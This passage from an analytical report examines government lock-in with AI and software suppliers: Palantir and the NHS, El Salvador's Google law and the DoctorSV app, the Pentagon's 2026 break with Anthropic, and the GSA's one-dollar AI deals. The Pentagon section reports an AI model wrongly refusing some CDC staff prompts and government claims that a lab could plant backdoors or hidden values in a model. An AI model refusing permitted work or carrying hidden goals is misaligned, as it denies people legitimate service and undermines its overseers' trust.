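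Palantir seems to expect to compete. It told MPs that it would use the extra time to "better position itself for future contracts" (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). If it bids, it will have nine years' experience of NHS data and a platform that hospitals already use. The cost of switching suppliers will also favor it. The NHS could offer to pay a challenger's transition costs, as the Inland Revenue did, but it would have to set aside the money before the competition opens in 2027.

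## El Salvador's law committing the state to Google

Unlike England, which chose Palantir through a contract, El Salvador named its supplier in a statute. On September 5, 2023, its Legislative Assembly passed the General Law for the Digital Modernization of the State, which names Google as the government's "strategic partner" and reserves at least $500 million for its services. The law gives Google the first chance to meet a public body's needs, outside the normal procurement rules, but doesn't exclude other suppliers.

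### What the law gives Google

A week before the vote, Google Cloud's *Google plans to establish operations in El Salvador* (2023) announced a seven-year partnership in digital government, health care and education, "pending legislative approval". The seven-year term does not appear in the law. The table lists the main provisions of Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Decreto N.° 840*.

| Article | Provision |
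|---|---|
| 2 | The strategic partner is Google, including its affiliates and successors |
| 4 | Public bodies' budgets for Google's services must be able to reach at least $500 million in total while the partnership lasts |
| 7 | Each public body signs its own agreement with Google |
| 8 | A body asks Google for a proposal first, and may hold a competition if nothing Google offers meets its requirements |
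| 12 | The ministry in charge must hear Google's opinion before it issues rules for applying the law |
| 14 | The law overrides conflicting laws, and the procurement law does not apply to it |
| 15 | Google and the executive branch agree on how to settle disputes |

If Google offers a ministry data storage for $1 million a year and the offer meets the requirements, the ministry can place the order without finding out whether a rival would charge $800,000. Article 14 also allows a public body to go straight to a competition instead. It isn't clear from the wording whether the body needs special technical and economic reasons to do so, but on either reading other companies can still win government work.

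The $500 million comes to about $71 million a year over seven years. Article 4 requires the finance ministry to make the money available, but Article 5 lets each government body decide whether Google's services suit its needs. The law by itself therefore sets aside money for Google without requiring anyone to spend it. The underlying agreement may guarantee sales, but the government hasn't published it. Even if it doesn't, a body with money set aside for Google has an obvious reason to spend it there.

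The economist Rafael Lemus argued that the deal violated Article 228 of the constitution, which bars officials from committing public money without an approved budget (El Salvador Now, *More Gaps Found in “Google Legislation” in El Salvador*, 2023). But the constitution lets the legislature authorize spending in future years, and the government could argue that the legislature had done so here. Anabel Belloso, an opposition legislator, accepted that the legislature has this power but wanted a special budget showing how much the state would spend each year. Another opposition legislator, Johnny Wright, said the law created a "monopolistic regime". That overstates what the law says, but it may prove accurate in practice if Google can offer something adequate for most needs.

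### The unpublished agreement

The law contains no tax exemption or secrecy clause. The government had announced tax breaks for technology companies separately a few months earlier, according to Nearshore Americas. The foreign ministry classified the Google contract for seven years, saying disclosure could harm international relations.

President Nayib Bukele announced the agreement with Google on his own social media account. When someone later asked his office for a copy, its information officer declared the document "nonexistent" in the office's files (Presidencia de la República de El Salvador, *Ref. UAIP 052-2023*, 2023). If the classification runs its full term, Salvadorans will first see the terms around 2030, when the partnership is due to end. Until then they can't check whether the contract has a break clause, an audit right or limits on how Google may use their data.

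Centro Nacional de Registros' *Acuerdo No. 258-CNR/2023* (2023) records that the national registry's board voted in November 2023 to join the partnership. Staff expected faster purchasing and prices below Google's list price, though those prices could still be higher than a competitor's. The registry's order form appears to run for 120 months, which would outlast the partnership, and then renews automatically each year unless either side gives 30 days' notice.

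### What DoctorSV's AI does and what its doctors do

The partnership's best-known product is DoctorSV, a free public health app built on Google Cloud and Google's Gemini model. At its launch on November 13, 2025, Bukele called it one of the first major results of the Google agreement, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Launches DoctorSV, the World’s First Nationwide AI-Powered Medical System* (2025).

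A patient creates a record in the app, enters symptoms and speaks to a doctor by video. The AI listens to the conversation, summarizes it and suggests possible diagnoses based on clinical protocols and medical literature, as the program's director, Manuel Bello, explained in Diario La Página's *Doctor SV apuesta por la inteligencia artificial como herramienta de apoyo* (2026). Google's *More care for all* (Gupta and Eddé, 2026) says the AI also suggests treatment plans and warns of serious risks. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can send a prescription to a pharmacy or order free laboratory tests.

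In April 2026 the government extended the service to chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Patients fill in a questionnaire, and the software looks for risk factors and orders laboratory tests automatically. It then classifies the results for a doctor and follows up with patients who stop their treatment. Bukele said human doctors would still handle daily appointments while AI agents would work "separately and in parallel", according to MercoPress' *Bukele bets on Google to build "world's best health system"* (2026).

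A doctor on a video call can reject a bad suggestion, but if the questionnaire wrongly marks someone as low-risk, a doctor might never look at the case.

### Usage and accuracy claims

DoctorSV's managers reported 5.4 million consultations in its first year, two million registered users and more than 3,300 doctors, according to *DoctorSV acumuló 5,4 millones de consulta en El Salvador* (Díaz Díaz, 2026). The consultation figures are at least consistent with one another. The total was 1.5 million in mid-April, which implies an average of about 18,500 a day from then until November, close to the 18,000 a day that a Google executive gave in April.

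The user counts are less consistent. Google reported in July that 2.3 million people had used the platform, more than the number registered four months later. Periódico Equilibrium's *DoctorSV registra 5.4 millones de consultas en primer año* (2026) gives 1.4 million downloads, which could be lower than the number of users because families share phones. Peña and Gressier's *Chronic Illnesses That A.I. Can’t Treat* reports that Rafael Aguirre, secretary of a doctors' union, said only 5 percent of the population used the app. The official April figure of 1.1 million users would be about 17 percent. Google and the program both report that 97 percent of patients are satisfied, but neither explains how it measured this.

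The accuracy claims have a similar problem. *El Salvador launches DoctorSV, a pioneering digital health system in the world* (2025), from CAF, the development bank that helps finance the program, put diagnostic accuracy with AI at more than 93 percent. *DoctorSV’s 93% Accuracy Positions El Salvador as a Global Benchmark* (2025), from El Salvador in English, reports that a month later Bukele called the figure "validated" and a Google executive compared it with a regional average of around 50 percent. Nobody named a study to support either number. Even if both are right, the comparison doesn't show how much the AI helps, because the app's patients may have simpler complaints than patients elsewhere.

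At 18,000 consultations a day, 93 percent accuracy would mean 1,260 wrong diagnoses daily, and 50 percent would mean 9,000.

Hospital El Salvador's *Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of AI-Assisted Telemedicine to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy* describes a planned trial with 180 participants that will randomly give the AI to some of the program's doctors and not others. Three experts, who won't know which doctors had the AI, will read the anonymized notes and decide on the correct diagnosis. Stella Aslibekyan, an epidemiologist working on the project, said in April 2026 that the trial was under way, but in May the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting, with no results.

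This design is much better than a comparison with a regional average, but it has three weaknesses. First, the experts will rely on notes that the AI helped to produce. If the AI points a doctor toward a bladder infection, the doctor may not ask about the back pain that would suggest a kidney infection. The notes would then support the wrong diagnosis, so the experts might mark it correct. Second, the trial covers only first visits for certain acute illnesses, so it can't show whether the chronic-disease service works. Third, the state hospital that sponsors the trial also runs DoctorSV.

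The program's supporters can cite *Nationwide implementation of AI-assisted telemedicine in El Salvador* (Aslibekyan, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed letter in a regional journal of *The Lancet*. Bello and Edgardo von Euw, the program's scientific adviser, co-wrote the letter, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

### Better access and fewer clinics

The government and Google make a serious case for the app. El Salvador has too few doctors and clinics, especially in rural areas, and DoctorSV offers free consultations at any hour without a long journey. Officials estimate that about three million of the country's 6.4 million people have a chronic disease. Only six in ten people with high blood pressure and one in ten with kidney disease know they have it. Free tests could find many of these patients earlier, even if the AI is far from perfect. Iván Solano, president of the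 Medical College, objects to the app's preferential funding but accepts that it may be an immediate solution for some people, according to Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026).

Much of the money is borrowed. CAF (2023) approved a $77 million loan for telemedicine nine days after the Google law passed. In February 2026 the Assembly approved a second loan of up to $75 million, partly for 400 kiosks that dispense medicine. About $11.1 million of the first loan went to cloud storage, connectivity, equipment, consulting and external audits, according to Dinero's *With 57 votes, Assembly approves US$75 million loan for phase two*. The published figures don't show how much of the borrowed money reaches Google or whether that money counts toward the $500 million.

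While it built the app, the government cut the rest of the health service. A coalition of health groups counted 7,772 health workers dismissed in 2025, including general practitioners, nurses and primary-care staff, according to ORMUSA's *Monitoreo Economico Laboral de las Mujeres enero 2026* (2026). AI probably wasn't the original reason. The cuts were part of a fiscal adjustment prescribed by the International Monetary Fund, and another health forum had already counted 3,500 dismissals by May 1, 2025, six months before the launch, according to OUDH's *Foro Nacional de Salud contabiliza 3,500 trabajadores despedidos a la fecha* (2025).

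But the cuts make the state more dependent on the app. If DoctorSV failed, or the government fell out with Google, patients would have fewer clinics to go back to. Google says the platform uses a common international format for health records, which should make the data easier to move, but rehiring thousands of doctors and nurses would take much longer than moving the data.

The app also can't provide some of the care that patients lack. Jorge Calderón, a farmer with kidney disease, travels 224 kilometers each week for four hours of dialysis, according to Peña and Gressier. Medical protocol calls for 12 hours. He already has a diagnosis and needs more time on a dialysis machine.

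### Who could check the system

The Google law assigns oversight to the internal audit offices of the public bodies that buy the services. An outside check would have to come from institutions that Bukele heavily influences.

Bukele's party controls the legislature, which passed the second loan with 57 of its 60 votes. In May 2021 the legislature removed the Supreme Court's constitutional judges and the attorney general. The new attorney general dismantled the anti-corruption unit, according to Alvarado and Reyes's *Bukele’s Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment*. The judiciary has since lost its guaranteed minimum budget and planned to cut 1,045 posts in 2026. A 2024 personal data law gave supervision to a state cybersecurity agency whose director the president appoints. The ethics committee that oversees the DoctorSV trial has no public profile, according to El Salvador Now's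 *Bukele Hands Over Medical Management in El Salvador to Google’s AI* (2026).

These bodies could examine how DoctorSV handles patients' data and consent. Google says it encrypts DoctorSV's data. In the same article, it says Saudi patients' data stays in Saudi Arabia under the health ministry's control, but it makes no such statement about El Salvador. Valencia argues in *El Salvador Embarks on a Perilous A.I. Experiment* that patients' consent means little when the government keeps the agreement secret.

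That leaves the press, which has had some success. In August 2026 the news site El Faro published Alvarado and Reyes's investigation of a DoctorSV pharmacy contract. In May, Hospital El Salvador had hired a company run by Erick Vega, a close friend of President Bukele, to store and distribute the program's medicines. Bukele is godfather to one of Vega's sons. The hospital accepted bids for only three and a half hours and chose Vega's company from 14 bidders. Vega did not respond to El Faro's questions.

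This contract is separate from Google's, and the investigation doesn't suggest that Google was involved. The short window and the president's friendship with the winner raise concerns about favoritism, but they don't prove that anyone rigged the award. El Faro could report the details because the hospital used the public procurement system, which recorded the deadline and the number of bids. Orders placed with Google under Article 8 involve no rival bids, so reporters would have much less to compare. Salvadoran journalists also work under pressure, and some have been targets of Pegasus spyware, according to Global Voices.

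Google and the government also share an interest in calling DoctorSV a success, since Google is promoting it to other countries and Bukele presents it as one of his main achievements. Because the president may be the stronger party, this differs from ordinary regulatory capture, but patients still lack an independent body to take their side.

### A different AI company in the schools

Google's legal privileges evidently did not stop El Salvador's government from choosing another AI lab for public schools. On December 11, 2025, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would bring its Grok model to more than 5,000 public schools and over one million students within two years. Google's partnership also covers education, and its software was already the main learning platform in public schools.

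However, Grok can't simply take over DoctorSV's work. Another lab would have to connect its model to the app's medical records, adapt it to local clinical protocols and test it with doctors.

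## The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic and Palantir

The US Defense Department spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's model, Claude, from working military systems. At the start of the year, Claude was the only frontier model in use on the department's classified networks, which gave Anthropic de facto exclusivity there. Anthropic then refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. Palantir, whose software connected many military users to Claude, kept its role.

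### How Claude reached classified networks

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of the arrangement is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the facts neither side disputed in the lawsuit that followed.

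Anthropic's lead came partly from the slow clearance process. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 Anthropic became one of four labs with Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, but the other three were not yet established on the classified networks.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about both limits when it granted the clearance.

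These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it was running on a military system. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the department and its cloud companies would test before use. Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov comparable to that of Fujitsu's staff, who could secretly edit a post office's accounts.

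A lab can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which then requires no further action by the lab. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### Who owns Maven

Many military users reached Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers battlefield data and helps officers choose targets. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets through Maven during the 2026 US campaign in Iran.

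Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to apply commercial AI to military intelligence. Google was the main industry partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the work. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies.

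The platform holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and the tools that turn it into recommendations. If the Pentagon wanted another company to run Maven, it would probably have to negotiate with Palantir or build a substitute, even though it paid for the original. The difficulty of switching depends on the license, since governments sometimes keep rights to software they have funded.

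Google's withdrawal was also an early case of a supplier refusing military work. The Pentagon found a replacement, and seven years later it hired Google again as one of the four labs.

### The ultimatum and the ban

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chat portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace every usage restriction with "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft language for three months.

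On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms.

He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

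Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a major defense contractor, from selling Anthropic the computing power it runs on.

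Civilian agencies began cutting off access the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, but on the morning of March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei revised contract language, with a note that "we are very close here". Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued for democratic control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which he said belonged to the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives". Michael said the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.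 It saw the dispute as being over who should decide how the military uses Claude.

Michael also worried about relying on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Even so, a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a product that might require calling the company that makes it.

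At a court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the central issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued on technical grounds that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, and that a mistake could be grave.

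He argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people because no staff could read them all. A model could combine them into a profile of each person, and every step might still be legal.

Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that doesn't trust a company's model can simply stop buying it.

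The company's supporters were more concerned about the punishment than about the two limits. Trade associations for government contractors told the court their members feared being treated the same way without any prior findings. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about AI's risks. In October 2026, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that a ruling for the Pentagon would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported that month in DefenseScoop.

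Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends on what else the buyer can use. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". If so, Anthropic was withholding one product and could not block a policy. But the classified networks had no ready alternative in February, so the refusal could have constrained the military until the Pentagon cleared another lab. The Pentagon could fix that by clearing more labs, as it did within months, and didn't need to bar Anthropic from other customers' work.

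The Pentagon's argument would be stronger if every leading lab adopted the same limits, because a few private companies would then be setting national policy. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he assumed at least one rival, probably xAI, would tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". But if a willing rival is always available, a single lab's refusal is a weak check on the military. Anthropic's refusal mattered as much as it did because the Pentagon had allowed itself to depend on one lab.

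### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. The San Francisco case challenged the February 27 orders and a designation under a 2010 law. The Washington case challenged a second designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision or filing |
|---|---|---|
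| March 26 | San Francisco | Judge temporarily blocks the orders and the first designation |
| April 8 | Washington (appeals court) | Judges refuse to suspend the second designation |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | Washington (appeals court) | Judges uphold the second designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Washington (appeals court) | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

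The San Francisco judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which was dated after the February 27 orders and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or use hidden backdoors. The government later backed away from this claim, conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company.

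The government still argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's own moral views. This is a more serious concern than the supposed backdoors, because tests may not reveal everything a lab has trained into a model. But the same is true of every lab's models, so the concern is a better reason to test all suppliers independently than to exclude one.

The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses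 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Officials normally apply the supply-chain label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

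The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. In April, after the courts split, MeriTalk reported that in practice Anthropic could work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, and defense contractors could use Claude except on Pentagon projects.

The full appeals court had not decided by late November whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

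### How hard it was to replace Claude

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post on February 27. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Altman later admitted it was rushed. By May the Pentagon had cleared several more companies for its classified networks.

Signing a new contract did not make the new model ready to use. The military reportedly kept using Claude in Iran after the ban. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on it so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. In March, Reuters reported that military users were finding Claude hard to give up.

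Some contractors had built Claude into their products or written them with it, and they didn't know whether the ban covered work Claude had already helped produce. Their trade associations described canceled contracts, frozen partnerships and disrupted work.

The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline at the start of September, with the last tenth of the classified work still to move. On September 11, Vincent reported that officials expected to finish by October. That would be a delay of weeks, whereas HMRC needed years to leave Aspire.

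The evidence on whether the new models work as well is less clear. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still uncertain whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The reports of difficulty they cite date from March, before most of the migration, so Michael's September figures are a better guide to how much work has moved. But Michael had championed the change, and his figures don't show whether officers get worse answers from the new models or have to check those answers more carefully. To find out, the Pentagon would need to compare the old and new models on the same tasks.

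### Dependence in both directions

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology while it defended the ban in court. In April, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in the San Francisco ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using it, and the White House budget office began preparing rules that would let other agencies use it too.

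Mythos shows that much of a lab's bargaining power comes from control over its next model. Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies of Claude that the military already had, but it could decline to supply a newer model. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government can escape a supplier's veto by holding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This would protect it from a sudden shutdown. But frontier models become outdated within months, so an agency with its own copy would soon have to go back to a lab or accept a weaker system than its rivals have.

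Anthropic also had a lot to lose. It estimated that the full ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

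Most of that potential loss came from the ban's effect on other customers. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was small by comparison, so the company could afford to give it up over a principle. The government's power to frighten away a supplier's other customers is much harder to resist. A smaller company that earned most of its income from the military would probably have accepted Hegseth's terms.

### Palantir's work without competition

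The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Anthropic by adding model suppliers, but it has given Palantir more work. According to a draft memo described in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials on August 4, 2026, to set aside up to $244 million for Palantir's services. They were to fund the work through March 2027 and look for more money for the period up to December 2028.

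If the full $244 million covers the eight months to March 2027, it comes to about $30 million a month. Each of the four labs' contracts in July 2025 had a ceiling of about $8 million a month.

Feinberg explained the spending in general terms, saying that Palantir was helping to find delays in producing and maintaining important munitions and the vehicles that deliver them. But he didn't name the programs that would receive the money. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reports that Feinberg also didn't address the justifications officials must provide for sole-source awards. Wakeman describes the memo as an order to find uses for Palantir's software.

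There may be a good case for using Palantir. Its software already connects to much of the relevant data, and the military was short of munitions. Officials could also write the justifications later, when they place individual orders. But once the deputy secretary has told officials to spend money on Palantir, they have little reason to ask whether another company could do the job.

The Army made a larger commitment to Palantir in August 2025, when it replaced 75 separate contracts with one enterprise agreement. The agreement can last up to ten years and caps spending at $10 billion, though the Army can spend much less. The Army expects to receive software faster and avoid reseller fees. However, each of the old contracts would eventually have expired, giving the Army a reason to consider other suppliers. A single agreement provides fewer such occasions and makes leaving Palantir a much bigger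 decision.

Maven is also spreading through the military. In 2025 the Marine Corps chose it as a command-and-control system, and the Army and US Northern Command connected it to Vantage, an Army data platform. Each new group of users makes Maven more useful to the others and harder to replace. Palantir's exclusivity therefore comes from ownership, habit and contracts awarded without competition, not from any law that excludes its rivals.

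Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, starting with the systems that hold its data. They accept that this would be costly and inefficient at first. HMRC had to rebuild its technical staff before it could leave Aspire, which suggests they are right about both the need and the cost.

### What the published contracts contain

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contract documents with the four labs, many of them heavily redacted. The July 2025 agreements called for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", a phrase that could describe almost anything the armed forces do. The possible uses included warfighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decisions.

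All four agreements also contain an "information sharing" provision under which the labs and the Pentagon give each other information. A lab can therefore learn a good deal about what the military needs before the next contract, as Palantir learned about the NHS's needs. This gives the four labs an advantage over companies outside the program, though not necessarily over each other.

The documents include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent contracts with the other companies. Without them, the public can't compare the terms Anthropic rejected with those its competitors accepted.

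### Why contracts are a weak way to govern military AI

Both of Anthropic's limits concerned major public questions, but they existed only as terms in a supplier's usage policy. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement was never designed for it. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so Anthropic's limits did not carry over when the Pentagon switched to another lab.

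The parties can also change the terms quickly and with little scrutiny. After employees and users objected to OpenAI's deal, Altman announced amendments on social media on March 2, three days after the original announcement. Under one amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws.

Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the result includes detailed profiles of 200 Americans. The Pentagon could say that it didn't intend to monitor them and that the search was lawful. OpenAI might disagree, but the Pentagon would be the first to decide what the words meant.

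Suppliers also tend to get remedies late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterward. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, which is more flexible and falls outside the main procurement rules. The usual disputes law does not apply to these agreements, so Anthropic has only the protections it negotiated.

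A lab could end the contract, but by then the military would already have used the model in the way the lab opposed. The Washington Post's report about commanders in Iran suggests that the government might not let the lab withdraw in wartime.

When the military uses a model through Palantir's Maven platform, the lab may have separate agreements with the Pentagon and Palantir, while Palantir has its own contract with the Pentagon. A limit in the lab's agreement with the Pentagon may not apply on Palantir's platform. A lab that learns of a violation would first have to work out which party, if any, had broken a promise to it.

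Technical controls may be stronger than contract terms because they can stop a use before it happens. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, where it can monitor them and maintain a "safety stack" of filters, and that its own security-cleared staff are involved. If this is accurate, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, which could not interfere with its models after they were deployed, with a supplier that can.

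But OpenAI's agreement also permits any lawful use, and Tillipman points out that it isn't clear which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models free of policy constraints that "may limit lawful military applications", so the Pentagon would probably expect OpenAI to remove the filter.

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. Congress could, for example, define domestic surveillance by AI and say when a weapon needs a human decision. Those rules would apply no matter which lab supplied the model, and elected officials would have written them, as Hegseth said they should.

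## American rules on lock-in and audit for government AI

Civilian agencies in the United States got several AI models much more easily than the Pentagon did, because the companies charged almost nothing for them. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main civilian purchasing agency, negotiates discounts for all agencies through a program called OneGov. From August 2025, it offered agencies leading AI products for a dollar or less. None of these deals was exclusive, by law or by contract, but a year of nearly free use could make one company's product hard to give up.

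### The one-dollar deals

GSA (2025) announced the first deal, with OpenAI, on August 6, 2025. GSA added Anthropic six days later, and Google followed on August 21. The table compares the opening prices with those in GSA's *Buy SI*, a buying guide updated on November 25, 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI.)

| Product | Opening price | Price in late November 2026 |
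|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50 percent off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 | 40 percent off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Unchanged until February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were due to end on September 30, 2026. OpenAI's new terms began the next day. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic kept its $1 price for another month and then followed OpenAI. Google has postponed the decision.

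Both new agreements charge by the token, a fragment of text, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and its deal includes "most-favored pricing protections" and a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). But with a percentage discount, if a company raises its list price by 20 percent, the discounted price rises by 20 percent too.

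Usage is even harder to predict. Suppose an agency has 4,500 staff who each use 1 million tokens a month, and 500 who run AI agents that use 30 million each. At $5 per million tokens, half the list price of $10, the agency pays $97,500 a month, or about $1.2 million a year. The 500 heavy users account for 77 percent of the bill. If another 500 people start using agents, the annual cost rises to about $2 million.

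GSA credits its AI agreements with $1.4 billion in savings and says they reached about 3.5 million federal employees. The savings figure, about $400 per employee, probably includes subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at full price. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the new discount will save the government another $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from a 40 percent discount, the government would be paying $1.5 billion for Claude services with a list price of $2.5 billion.

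### A low price as a bid for the renewal

Suppose it costs a company $2 million to supply an agency for a year, and the company charges $1. During that year, staff store their projects in the product and build it into their daily work, so moving to a rival would cost the agency $3 million. On a two-year renewal, the company can charge up to $1.5 million a year more than its rival before switching would save the agency money. That could bring in up to $3 million extra, which is more than the roughly $2 million the company lost in the first year.

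The bet pays off only if the switching cost is larger than the loss. If the staff had used two products side by side, switching might cost only $500,000, and the company would end up $1.5 million short.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, calls this practice "buying-in" and warns officials about it. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who criticized the Pentagon's "regulation by contract", thinks the danger with AI is mostly behavioral. An agency may be able to export its files, but people dislike rebuilding their habits. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Taking away a popular tool could also lead staff to use unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization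 had not approved.

GSA says in its defense that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long procurement. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing arm, also says GSA wants more companies to join, to expand choice and competition. GSA separately runs USAi, a platform for evaluating AI models, though agencies now pay for it.

The renewals so far give this defense some support. OpenAI and Anthropic offered discounts when they renewed, and three competitors still charge less than a dollar. An agency that compares several products during the cheap period should also be able to bargain better. Agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, but that count doesn't show whether they compared products or each picked one and kept it. FedScoop has also reported that the Department of Health and Human Services gave Anthropic a sole-source award, so agencies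 don't always hold a competition even when they have many products to choose from.

### Microsoft's free upgrades

Microsoft had already run a similar promotion for federal agencies. In 2021, after Russian hackers broke into several departments, it offered the government free upgrades to its more expensive "G5" software licenses, which include additional security tools. It also offered consultants to install them.

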